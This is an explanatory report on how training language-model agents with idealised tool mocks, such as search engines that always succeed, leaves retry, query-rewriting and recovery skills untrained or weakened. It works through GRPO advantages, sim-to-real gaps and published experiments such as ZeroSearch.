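# How oversimplified tool mocks in agent training produce policies that fail with real tools

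## Agents, tools and the substitutes used to train them

A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps, calling outside tools such as a search engine, a database or a booking system and reading what they return. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Real tools are poorly suited to this because they cost money, respond slowly and sometimes change things in the world, so developers often replace them during training with substitutes that have the same names. The simplest substitute, a mock, returns a prepared and usually correct response to every call.

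An agent trained only with mock tools may do badly in production, where it uses real tools for real tasks and a search can time out or return nothing useful. Training may never have taught the model to reword a query or try another source, or it may have weakened that habit in a model that already had it, and these two explanations need separate evidence.

### The agent loop

The model receives a task, writes some reasoning and then writes a tool call in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either makes another call or gives a final answer. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this a "reasoning-action-observation loop" in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*. An observation is whatever text the agent receives after an action, including an error message or an empty list. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing the next action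 from everything it has seen so far.

A transcript in *ZeroSearch* (2025), which describes a method for training search agents, gives an example of the loop. The agent is asked where Clara Novello's father was born. Its first query repeats the question almost word for word, and none of the five snippets returned gives a birthplace, but one mentions "Vincent Novello's eldest daughter". The agent infers the father's name, searches for Vincent Novello's place of birth, and answers London. The name Vincent is not in the question, so the agent could not have written the second query without reading the response to the first.

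A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. When it ends, the training software computes a reward, a number for how well the attempt went. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward only on the final answer, not on the steps that led to it. The reward is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the agent's words that are in the reference answer, and the share of the reference answer's words that are in the agent's answer. If the reference is "London, England" and the agent writes "London", the shares are 1 and 1/2 and the reward is 2/3.

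The update then compares rollouts with one another. In the method that Zhang and colleagues use, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the agent attempts the same question several times, and each rollout *i* with reward *R*ᵢ receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of eight rollouts earn 1 and four earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful rollouts get +1 and the failed ones get −1. Training then makes the actions in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failed ones less probable, with a cap on how far any one update can move the policy. Every action in a successful rollout gets credit, including a search that found nothing.

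Training usually leaves the text of tool responses out of the policy update. *ZeroSearch* excludes the returned documents because the agent did not write them, and in a test with a small Llama model this raised the average score across seven question sets from 34.5 to 36.1. A tool response therefore affects the policy indirectly, through what the agent does after reading it and the result.

### A research assistant with two search tools

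From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a research assistant must find out who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery and when it opened. The assistant has a main search tool, which covers the current web and returns snippets within a second or two, and an archive search, which covers old newspapers and official reports and takes about half a minute.

One call to the main search is sometimes enough to answer the question. But the call can also time out, return five pages about a hotel called The Lighthouse, or return an outdated page with the wrong engineer's name. The assistant then has to wait and try again, reword the query, or use the slower archive.

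### Why training runs avoid real tools

The most obvious reason to use substitutes is cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one pass over 30,000 training questions, with 8 rollouts per question and an average of 3 searches per rollout, takes 720,000 calls and costs over $500 at commercial rates. That is less than a tenth of a cent per call, if the true figure is close to $500. Prices vary a good deal, though. *ZeroSearch* estimates $586.70 for only about 64,000 queries, using the price list of SerpApi, a company that sells access to search results. At that rate, 720,000 calls would cost roughly $6,600. A well-funded laboratory could afford either sum once, but researchers repeat runs to tune their settings and must pay each time. Substitutes also cost money. For the same 64,000 queries, *ZeroSearch* estimates that renting the processors for its simulated search engine costs between $17.70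 and $70.80, depending on the size of the model.

Speed is a separate problem because a rollout cannot continue until its observation arrives. *EnvFactory* (2026) lists network latency as one cause of unstable reinforcement learning on real services. *SynthTools* (2025) lists other obstacles: access keys, usage quotas, rate limits (caps on calls in a given period) and interfaces that change or disappear. *Agent-World* (2026) notes that many real services restrict access. By contrast, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes up to 10,000 isolated, resettable environments running in parallel on developers' own machines.

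Simulated tools also avoid real side effects during training, such as the many wrong bookings an agent would make while learning to book hotels. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, sends every call to a simulator, partly to avoid affecting outside systems and partly to avoid service outages. *ParaAgent* (2026) also mentions privacy risks. Avoiding outages has a drawback, because the finished agent will have to cope with them.

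The last reason is repeatability. The agent attempts each task many times, and if the same call in the same situation returns different observations, the same action can look good in one rollout and bad in the next. Lyu and colleagues point out that the resulting updates may even have opposite signs. For each task, they keep a list of earlier calls and responses, which the simulator checks before it writes anything new. The lists stay short, with about 30 entries on average by the end of training. Reusing these responses steadies the learning signal, but a simulator that follows the list strictly cannot reproduce a call that fails once and succeeds when the agent repeats it.

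### Four kinds of substitute

A substitute is anything that answers tool calls during training in place of the production tool. The table shows what four kinds of substitute might return when the research assistant searches for "Port Ellery lighthouse designer".

| Substitute | Source of the response | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mock | A line that a developer wrote in advance | "Anna Reith designed the Port Ellery lighthouse, which opened in 1871." |
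| Recorded responses | Saved output of the real tool | Five snippets saved last March; the third names Reith, the others concern the hotel |
| Working program with its own database | A search that really runs, over a local collection | "2 results: *Harbour works at Port Ellery*; *Reith, Anna (engineer)*" |
| Language model playing the tool | Text that the model composes on the spot | "Doc 1: Completed in 1871 to plans by Anna Reith, the Port Ellery light…" |

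A fixed mock may return the same response however well the query is written. Recorded responses keep the clutter of the real tool's output, but they exist only for calls already made. A working program computes its response, so a better query can bring a better result. One example is SearchGym's local search engine, which searches about 3,600 generated documents. Programs can also keep state, so a booking made in step two is still there in step five.

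A language model can simulate almost any tool from a description of it. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses one to supply the feedback for reinforcement learning without building an environment. The simulated output looks plausible but may be false. When the simulated search engine in *ZeroSearch* was queried about second place in the 2018 Tour de France, it correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but put Geraint Thomas, the winner, third.

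*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that a simulated tool's output mostly does not need to be true. Its example is a simulated weather service that returns "Seattle, April 18: light rain, 52 °F". Whether it really rained matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, reads the returned fields and gives an answer consistent with them. That seems correct for calls that work, but an agent can learn all four skills from a substitute without any practice at handling calls that fail. Developers need a substitute with fidelity, a close match to the real tool in the respects that affect the agent's choices, which may not include accurate weather.

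Real systems often combine these kinds of substitute. The simulator in *ParaAgent* first uses fixed rules to check that the tool exists and that the call has the required parameters. For valid calls, a language model tuned on real requests and responses writes the reply, and a cache stores both real and simulated responses for reuse. The developers drew on 241,949 recorded request-response pairs for this.

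Researchers in this field use the word "mock" loosely. Lyu and colleagues use it for a language model that simulates the tools, while *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) uses it for tools that run against real databases or state files. Here it refers only to the kind of substitute in the first row of the table.

### Where the word "mock" comes from

The term "mock" comes from software testing. At a programming conference in 2000, Tim Mackinnon, Steve Freeman and Philip Craig presented "mock objects", which are dummy versions of the parts that the code under test normally works with. The Agile Alliance, an association of software developers, gives the example in its glossary of a mock database that returns "canned" answers and also checks that the program queries it in the expected way.

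Strictly speaking, only an object that does that second job is a mock. *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (Fowler, 2007) reserves the word for objects that carry expectations about the calls they should receive. It calls an object that only returns canned answers a stub, and one with a working but simplified implementation, such as an in-memory database, a fake. In these terms, the fixed mock of agent training is a stub and the working program is a fake. *Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007), whose terms Fowler follows, divides stubs further into Saboteurs, which supply errors, and Responders, which supply valid values and include the mock that always returns the right answer.

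Programmers want predictable answers from the substitutes they use in testing. Meszaros describes a test that expects a time display to show the word "Midnight". With the real system clock, the test hardly ever passes. With a stub that always reports midnight, a failure points to the display code, because nothing else has changed. Substitutes can also make tests faster and prevent harmful side effects. Meszaros reports that tests ran 50 times faster after in-memory hash tables replaced the database, and in Fowler's example a substitute keeps tests from emailing real customers. Meszaros still advises keeping at least one test that runs without the substitute, because production will have a different configuration.

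Testing a program does not change it. The display code is the same after a thousand runs against the stubbed clock, and if a programmer has written a branch for handling a broken clock, that branch is still there, though untested. An agent in training has no such separate branch. What it does after a timeout depends on the same numerical weights that every update adjusts, and the observations behind those updates all came from the substitute. Training with a Responder can therefore leave the agent itself unprepared for failures, whereas testing with one only leaves the programmer unsure how the program handles them.

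### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

Robotics researchers have long trained controllers in simulation and watched them do worse on real machines. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry the standard measure over to language-model agents. For a policy π,

G(π) = score with the substitute − score with the real tool

where both scores use the same metric. If the research assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with the mock and 60 with the real search tools, G is 30 percentage points.

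Liu and colleagues trace the gap to mismatches in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what earns reward. Simplified mocks are mainly a mismatch in how the environment responds. Agents trained under idealised assumptions, they write, expect "immediate and perfect success" and then meet timeouts and partial failures. Their paper is a research agenda, and the error rates it reports concern a different mismatch, the user's language, so the claim about timeouts needs separate experiments. GPT-5's error rate in tool calls, for instance, rises from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones.

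An agent that fails everywhere has a G of zero, so the score with the real tool matters as much as the gap. A large gap does not by itself show that training with the mock harmed the policy. If neither the web nor the archive holds an answer to 15 of the assistant's 100 questions, but the mock supplied one for each, no policy could find those answers with the real tools, and half of the 30-point gap would remain however the assistant was trained. To isolate the mock's effect on the policy, an experimenter has to train a second assistant with a different substitute, change nothing else, and test both on the same questions with the same real tools.

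## Why a tool that always answers leaves search and recovery untrained

Suppose the research assistant trains with a mock that returns Anna Reith's name and the year 1871 whatever query it receives. The assistant will learn to call the tool, read the response and answer, but it may still handle a failed search badly. No search fails in training, so the reward never depends on how the assistant responds to failure. Every attempt succeeds, so a training method that compares attempts has no differences in success to learn from. And if the developer penalizes each call, any search beyond the first lowers the reward, which discourages habits such as checking a second source.

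Only the penalty for tool calls directly discourages a habit the assistant may already have. The lack of tool failures and the equal rewards mostly leave its habits unchanged, which does little harm if the starting model already recovers well from failures, but a lot if it doesn't.

### Failures that never happen

A training update changes the probability of actions the agent took during its rollouts. If the tool never times out in those rollouts, the agent never acts after a timeout, so the update doesn't directly train it to repeat the call, reword the query or give up when one occurs. The agent can end up with a shallow policy, one that succeeds only when the first tool call works and returns what the task needs.

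A small calculation shows how much a shallow policy can lose with real tools. Suppose that each call to the main search times out 10% of the time, that a query is useful 60% of the time, that an identical query always gives the same result, and that the assistant may make three calls. It could follow any of these policies:

- **Search once:** make one call and answer from whatever comes back.
- **Repeat:** send the same query until a useful result arrives or the calls run out.
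- **Adapt:** send the same query again after a timeout, but reword it after a useless result.

Searching once succeeds only if the call gets through and the query is useful:

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.540

Repeating makes it almost certain that one of the three calls gets through, but it cannot improve a bad query:

(1 − 0.1³) × 0.6 = 0.999 × 0.6 = 0.599

If the assistant adapts, it gets up to three chances, each with a 0.54 probability of success. A timeout provides no information about the query, so repeating the call is as likely to succeed as the original call was.

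1 − (1 − 0.54)³ = 1 − 0.46³ = 0.903

The table compares these scores with those on two mocks. The perfect mock always returns the right answer. The random mock times out and returns useless results as often as the real tool, but whether a result is useful is randomly redrawn on every call, even when the query has not changed.

| Policy | Perfect mock | Random mock | Real tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search once | 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
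| Repeat | 1 | 0.903 | 0.599 |
| Adapt | 1 | 0.903 | 0.903 |

All three policies get the same score with the perfect mock, so a developer can't tell them apart from the training results. However, the sim-to-real gap is 0.097 for an assistant that adapts and 0.460 for one that searches once.

The random mock fails at realistic rates, but agents cannot learn from it to rewrite bad queries. Each time an agent sends a bad query, it has a 60% chance of getting a useful result, regardless of earlier calls, so repeating the query works as well as improving it. An agent that learns to repeat queries scores 0.903 in training and 0.599 in production. Rewriting is worth learning only if the mock keeps returning useless results for a bad query until the agent changes it.

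A language model that simulates a tool by writing a new response to every call can behave like the random mock. Lyu and colleagues prevent this by giving their simulator a list of earlier calls, so that a repeated call gets the stored response. But their simulator also reuses a stored response for any call it classifies as equivalent in meaning. A real search engine can return different pages when an agent replaces one word with a synonym, and an agent trained with such a simulator would have little chance to learn that.

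The figures for the real tool depend on the assumptions that each call has a 10% chance of timing out, regardless of earlier calls or the quality of the query, and that each new wording has a 60% chance of being useful, even if earlier wordings failed. They also depend on the assistant always recognising a useless result and always answering correctly from a useful one.

Real searches often break these assumptions. If no wording works for a fifth of the questions and each wording has a 75% chance of working for the rest, the average stays at 60%, but adapting scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.325³) = 0.773 instead of 0.903. The other two policies' scores don't change. If timeouts come from outages that last for the whole task, repeating scores 0.540, the same as searching once, and adapting scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.842. Adapting stays ahead in both cases, but by less than in the table.

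### Rollouts that all succeed

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the assistant attempts the lighthouse question eight times with the perfect mock and earns a reward of 1 every time. Each reward equals the mean, so the numerator is always 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every action in all eight rollouts therefore gets an advantage of 0. Even if one rollout included a clever rewording and another a pointless repeat, neither becomes more or less probable.

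A single failure changes this. With seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65. Groups with no failures become common as an agent improves. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability 0.9, 43% of groups of eight have no failures. At 0.99, 92% do.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a shift in this direction for a model that solves Countdown, a number puzzle, with a tool. The researchers sampled 16 responses per puzzle at several points in training, and the share of puzzles with 16 correct responses grew. In one of their training runs, the share with no correct responses shrank, which helps because a group of equal failures gives no signal either.

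Lyu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the agent takes nearly the same action every time. They give the example of an instruction that spells out its own workflow: check the logs, verify the state of the database, then roll back. Following it is the best policy, so the rollouts hardly differ. They bound the size of the expected update using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

‖E[∇log π · A]‖ ≤ √E[‖∇log π‖²] × √Var(A)

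Here ∇log π is the change in the model's weights that would make an action more probable, and A is the action's advantage. As the variance of A approaches zero, so does the expected update. The proposed remedy is to move the details from the instruction to a simulated user, whom the agent has to question.

Hard tasks make rewards differ between rollouts again, because the agent asks good questions in some and not in others. But the simulated tools still respond reliably, so the agent can get a strong learning signal from these tasks and learn nothing about timeouts.

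Including tool errors in training doesn't guarantee that a policy learns to recover from them. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO treats errors only as sparse negative rewards. If every rollout that hits an error fails, the update makes all the actions in those rollouts less probable, but there is no successful recovery to reinforce. Some rollouts have to recover by chance before training can make recovery more common.

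### Habits that cost a call and gain nothing

Developers sometimes subtract a small penalty, say 0.02, from the reward for each call to keep agents fast and cheap. With the perfect mock, the policies of searching once, repeating and adapting all stop after one successful call, so each scores 0.98. The penalty doesn't count against the ability to adapt, because an agent with that ability never needs to use it.

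The penalty of 0.02 per call does discourage habits that operate when nothing has gone wrong. An assistant that always confirms its answer with another search makes two calls and scores 0.96, while one that stops after the first call scores 0.98. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four of eight rollouts confirm and four don't, the mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the rollouts with a confirming search get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. Those are the same advantages as in a group where four rollouts fail outright and four succeed. A penalty of 0.002 would give the same result. Once every answer is correct, the penalty on calls is the only thing left to learn from.

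With real tools, confirming an answer with a second search can raise the average score. The main search may return a silent error, meaning a wrong, partial or outdated response with no error message, such as the old page that names the wrong engineer. If that happens in 5% of tasks and a second search always catches it, an assistant that searches once scores 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 and one that confirms scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. With the perfect mock, the assistant that searches once scores higher, because there are no errors to correct. Confirmation raises the average score whenever it corrects more than one answer in fifty.

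With the real tool from the earlier table, adapting takes 1.67 calls on average and scores about 0.869 after the charge, compared with 0.520 for searching once. The benefit of recovery easily outweighs the charge when searches can fail, so the charge itself is not the mistake.

How often this happens depends on the reward. Zhang and colleagues reward only the final answer in SearchGym, so an extra search doesn't lower the reward unless the agent runs out of turns. *Learning to Use Tools* found that reinforcement learning raised the average number of working tool calls per rollout from below one to about one. This is expected when one reliable call is enough, but it does not show that training removed a habit of making more.

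### Losing a habit or never forming one

A perfect mock can remove an agent's ability to recover only if the model already had that ability. Language models learn from text in which people rerun commands and rephrase searches, so a model may retry sensibly before it has any training with tools.

Developers also have a way to protect such habits. Many training runs subtract a KL penalty, which is a coefficient β times a measure of how far the agent's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. In the simple case of one choice between confirming and answering at once, the reward and the penalty balance when

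odds of confirming after training = odds before × exp(−0.02 / β)

If the starting model confirms half the time, it still confirms 38% of the time after training with a β of 0.04, and 12% with a β of 0.01. A KL penalty can therefore preserve part of the habit, but doing so lowers the reward. These figures assume raw rewards. When a group splits evenly, GRPO scales the reward difference from 0.02 to 2, so β would have to be a hundred times larger to preserve the habit equally well.

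The KL penalty does less for recovery after a failure. It compares the agent with the starting model only on the text of the rollouts, so if no rollout contains a timeout, it never compares what the two would do after one. It can then help only indirectly, by limiting how far the weights move overall.

Training in one situation can damage an agent's behaviour in another. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) distinguishes situations that an agent meets early from those it reaches only after mastering the early ones. An agent that starts out good at the later situations can lose that skill while it practises the early ones, because the same network handles both. In one example, a model forgot how to manipulate objects before it had learned to open a drawer, and then struggled to relearn the skill. The paper concerns reinforcement learning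 in general, not language models, but an agent trained with a perfect mock is in a similar position because it never reaches the situations that follow a timeout.

To tell whether training with a mock weakened a habit or only failed to strengthen it, an experimenter needs to measure the habit in three versions of the model: before training, after training with the mock, and after the same training with a substitute that sometimes fails. Each version should continue from the same history ending in a failure, so that differences in earlier behavior don't affect the result. Suppose the starting model retries after 40% of timeouts and the version trained with failures retries after 90%. If the mock-trained version still retries after 40%, training with the mock failed to strengthen a habit that training could have built. If it retries after only 10%, training with the mock also weakened the habit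 the model started with.

It also helps to test how the agent responds when the error message tells it what to do next. An agent that changes course only when given such advice still knows how to recover but has lost the tendency to do so. Recovery has to be measured separately from the ordinary score, as *Bench2Robust* (2026) recommends, because a general improvement at the task can hide a decline in recovery.

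### Agents before and after training with clean tools

No published experiment seems to meet all of these conditions, but several come close, and their results conflict. The clearest signs of erosion come from *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the response to a model's first tool call with an error, such as a timeout or a server-overload message. The model got credit only if it then made a correct call. Liu and colleagues had proposed this kind of test in their research agenda, and the two groups share members.

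The comparison includes three small models before and after ToolRL, a published recipe that applies GRPO to clean examples of tool use. Subtracting each model's reported drop from its score without errors gives its accuracy after an error:

| Starting model | Accuracy without errors, before and after RL | Accuracy after an error, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.573 → 0.704 | 0.368 → 0.325 |
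| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.608 → 0.638 | 0.371 → 0.323 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.518 → 0.628 | 0.344 → 0.332 |

All three models became better at calling tools and slightly worse at recovering. The declines are small compared with their uncertainty (about ±0.07 each), and they are not three independent confirmations because the models were tested on the same 199 tasks. The training scored the name and parameters of each call against a reference and gave the agent no failing tool to respond to, which is not quite the same as training with perfect mocks.

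When the 3B model failed after ToolRL training, it wrote no tool call in 47% of cases, often telling the user to try again later. The scoring counts that as a failure, although it may be reasonable when a tool has rejected the agent's credentials.

Reinforcement learning without deliberate tool failures does not always damage recovery. Zhou and colleagues also tested larger models trained with MUA-RL, which trains agents over several turns with simulated users. By the same subtraction, accuracy after an error was higher than in the untrained counterpart at 8 billion parameters (0.449 against 0.380) and at 32 billion (0.465 against 0.377), but lower at 14 billion (0.426 against 0.499).

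Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example transcripts, did far more harm. A version of the 3B model that imitated about 4,000 clean examples scored 0.598 without errors. After an error, it scored 0.021, compared with 0.371 for the starting model. Developers often fine-tune a model this way before reinforcement learning, so a finished agent's poor recovery may have begun during fine-tuning.

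In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how readily an agent changes its approach when a tool fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to look up places, distances and ticket prices in a simulated service with 12 tools. In training, valid calls always worked and invalid calls returned a basic error code. In the test, one tool returned a message that it was unavailable, and the agent could switch to another tool that did the same job. A score of 1 means that the agent changed its approach immediately.

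| Tool that fails | Before training | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance calculator | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Coordinate search | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Adult ticket price | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Reinforcement learning made the agent quicker to switch for one tool and slower for the other two. For the price tool, the score fell from 0.38 at training step 80 to 0.15 at step 280, while accuracy with working tools rose from about 74% to 91%. The agent seems to have lost some of its readiness to switch during training, at least for this tool.

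Under the published formula, the score falls as the agent repeats failed calls, but agents that made about three calls per task could not have averaged 0.01 that way. Lv and colleagues presumably gave zero to attempts that never switched. If so, a low score could mean either that the agent kept repeating failed calls or that it gave up.

Accuracy scores alone would have hidden the decline. Accuracy with a failing tool rose from between 21% and 25% before training to between 54% and 76% after reinforcement learning, because the agent had become much better at the tasks in general. When the error message named the replacement tool, the agent switched almost every time, scoring 0.99 or higher for all three tools. It could still act on an error message, but it had become less likely to look for an alternative by itself.

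Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against erosion in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a coding task and on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. Then they inserted a wrong action and let the starting model and the trained model continue from the same position. The trained model succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake cases, compared with 38.6% for the starting model, and in 38.5% of coding cases, compared with 22.9%.

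These errors were the agent's own, not tool faults, which may explain the result. A coding environment that works perfectly still rejects bad code, so the agent meets failed tests throughout training and gets a reward for fixing them. A fixed mock that returns the right answer to any query removes even that practice. Learning to recover depends on the agent's mistakes having consequences in training, which a completely reliable tool can still provide.

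Zhu and colleagues did find that another skill declined. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. A careless step does little harm when the agent has plenty of turns left to repair it. When the researchers varied the number of turns the agent was allowed, step quality held steady or improved slightly. Training had weakened the habit of taking careful steps because the usual conditions made it unnecessary, much as a perfect mock makes confirmation unnecessary.

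Checking can also become more common under reinforcement learning. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 attempts by an agent after supervised fine-tuning with 100 after further reinforcement learning. The later version more often recovered from failed commands and read back what it had written to confirm it. Recovery was still its weakest ability, and the researchers suspect it may need dedicated data or training methods.

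*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a study of a tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture, suggests why a reliable tool may not be enough to teach search and recovery. Training mainly reduced the mistakes that the tool caused on questions the model could already answer, and did less to help the model use the tool on questions it had been getting wrong. Of 370 questions that the model failed both without the tool and with it available, it never called the tool on 271.

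## What search substitutes teach about rewriting a query

Query refinement means changing a search query in response to poor or missing results. An agent can learn it from a search substitute only if better queries return better results.

Suppose the research assistant searches for "Ellery light" and gets five pages about the hotel. It can send the same words again, or it can try "Port Ellery lighthouse engineer". What it gains by rewriting is the difference between two probabilities:

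gain = P(useful result with the new query) − P(useful result with the old query)

If the new query works 75% of the time and the old one 20%, rewriting raises the success rate by 55 percentage points, and training will tend to reinforce rewriting. With the random mock from the previous section, the gain is always zero.

Rewriting a query gains an agent nothing when the search tool is a fixed mock, but it usually helps with a working search program. When a language model stands in for the search engine, whether rewriting helps depends on the instructions the developers gave the model.

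### How ZeroSearch simulates a search engine

The simulator in *ZeroSearch* is a language model that receives the agent's query, the original question and its correct answer. It is prompted to write five documents of about 30 words each, and swapping the word "useful" for "noisy" in the prompt changes their quality.

To build the simulator, the researchers had a language model answer questions with a real search engine and saved its queries and the documents it got back. Another model labelled each document useful if it contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy if it didn't. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write both kinds of document. They included the question and answer in the instructions so that the simulator could write about facts it hadn't learned.

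Noise increases during training. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of noisy documents is

pᵢ = pₛ + (b^(i/m) − 1)/(b − 1) × (pₑ − pₛ)

where pₛ is the starting probability, pₑ is the final one, and b controls how late the increase comes. With pₛ = 0, pₑ = 0.5 and the default b of 4, the probability halfway through training is

(4^0.5 − 1)/(4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167

Only a third of the increase has happened by then. The researchers wanted the agent to learn the format and the basic task before it met many bad results.

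They tested every agent with Google, whatever it had trained on. The table gives average scores for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model across seven question sets. The score is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer, ignoring minor formatting differences.

| Search engine in training | Average score with Google |
|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 8.82 |
| 14B simulator, instructions only | 31.50 |
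| 3B simulator, fine-tuned | 30.47 |
| 7B simulator, fine-tuned | 33.53 |
| 14B simulator, fine-tuned | 34.47 |
| Google | 32.81 |

The agent in the last row trained with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards correct answers and uses a working search engine. The agent trained on the fine-tuned 14B simulator beat the Search-R1 agent on six of the seven sets. Its average lead is only 1.66 points, and each setup has only one score, so chance may explain some of the difference. But even a tie would mean that an agent can learn to answer questions with Google without using it in training. Fine-tuning the 14B simulator added about three points, which the researchers attribute to a closer match with the style of real search results.

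The researchers also compared rising noise with noise fixed at 50%. The Qwen model averaged 34.47 with rising noise and 32.59 with fixed noise, and a Llama model averaged 36.07 and 34.84. They credit the gradual increase for the higher scores, but the fixed runs also had more noise. In the Qwen comparison, the rising noise started at zero and reached only 25%, averaging about 10% over the run, so the fixed run had roughly five times as much. Its lower score could come from the amount of noise rather than the order. The Llama comparison has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its rising noise averaged about 35%.

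### What the simulator leaves untaught

*ZeroSearch* reports scores and numbers of turns but doesn't measure how agents reword their queries. The limits described here therefore come from analyzing the simulator's design, not from the paper's findings.

One limit comes from giving the simulator the answer. Suppose the research assistant sends the single word "lighthouse". A real search engine receives only that word and probably returns general pages about lighthouses. The simulator also receives the full question about Port Ellery and the answer, "Anna Reith, 1871". If its instructions contain the word "useful", it can write a document that names her. The assistant then earns the same reward for a vague query as for a careful one.

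The other limit is that the software sets the probability of noise by the training step, not by the query. In the published samples for the query "sequel to The Alienist Caleb Carr", the useful documents name the sequel, *The Angel of Darkness*, while the noisy ones mostly discuss the original novel and its television adaptation. Both sets respond to the same query, so the agent's wording doesn't explain the difference.

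If the software redraws the noise for each search, the simulator behaves much like the random mock. At 25% noise, two searches have a 1 − 0.25² ≈ 0.94 chance of returning at least one useful set of documents, whether or not the agent rewords its query. The agent can learn the useful habit of recognising a bad result and searching again, but it gets little practice at working out what was wrong with the query.

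The wording of a query still has some effect on the simulator's output. The simulator writes documents for a particular query, and they may be worse when the query is off topic, even if the instructions call for useful ones. The examples used to tune it came from real searches, in which poor queries probably produced many of the noisy documents. Questions with several parts also require different queries for different parts. A developer could check how much wording matters by sending the simulator vague and specific versions of the same query, with "useful" in the instructions each time, and counting how often the answer appears for each version.

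The number of turns also doesn't show whether a model has learned to reword a query after a bad result. In a run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of turns fell sharply at first, as the model stopped making redundant calls, then rose with the reward and levelled off. Some of the additional turns may have been rewordings, but others may have been searches for the next fact in a chain.

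*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes *ZeroSearch* as a way for agents to learn robust query behaviour that carries over to different search engines. The published tests all use Google and score only the answers, so they support a narrower claim. A model that already knew how to reword queries and only had to learn how to call the tool would probably also score well with Google. The transcript about Clara Novello's father shows an agent using a clue from one search to write a better query, but it can't show where the agent got that ability.

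### Training with weak, random and empty search engines

Experiments with search engines of different quality give a better idea of what agents learn when searches fail. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately with each of four engines, all searching the same Wikipedia collection. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares an attempt's reward with a learned prediction rather than a group average. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven question sets, when each agent was tested with the engine it trained with.

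| Engine | How it finds passages | Searching during training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ignores the query | Soon stops | 0.241 |
| BM25 | Matches words | Gradually increases | 0.352 |
| E5, approximate | Matches meaning, with shortcuts | Moderate | 0.379 |
| E5, exact | Matches meaning | Moderate | 0.430 |

The random engine and BM25 both return many poor results, but they had opposite effects on how much the agent searched. Trying again can help with BM25, because a query that uses the right words finds better passages, while no query to the random engine is better than any other. Jin and colleagues write that the agent trained with BM25 needed several refined queries to find what it needed. Their training curves plot the number of searches, so they show that the agent tried more often but not that its later queries were better.

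A weak engine may therefore provide more practice at searching again than a strong one. The lower score with BM25 doesn't rule this out, because that agent was also tested with the weaker engine.

Jin and colleagues also tried to encourage good queries directly. They added 0.1 to an agent's reward when it gave a wrong answer but its searches had found a passage containing the right one. With this bonus, the average score for a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.389 to 0.340 with PPO and barely changed with GRPO, from 0.382 to 0.385. They suggest that the reward for a correct answer already encourages good queries, since an agent usually needs the right passage to answer correctly.

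A blog post from May 2026 describes retraining Search-R1 with two substitute search engines, one that returned misleading text from random documents and one that returned nothing. The results are suggestive at best, because the models had only 3 billion parameters and the post is not a peer-reviewed paper. In three runs with random documents, the agents started at about 1.1 searches per question and stopped searching within about 150 training steps. Empty results had no consistent effect. In one PPO run, the average rose from about 1.1 searches to 3.2. In another, it peaked at 4.5 before the model's output broke down and searching fell to zero. Other runs stayed close to one search per question, and at least one of those eventually collapsed too.

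The reward explains much of the difference. An agent that reads a random document may copy a wrong name from it when it could have answered correctly from memory, so searching lowers its average reward. After an empty result, the agent answers from memory, as it would have without searching. The reward included no penalty for calls, so training didn't discourage these useless searches. This doesn't explain why searching increased in some runs. The post suggests that PPO's exploration led the agents to search more when nothing counteracted it.

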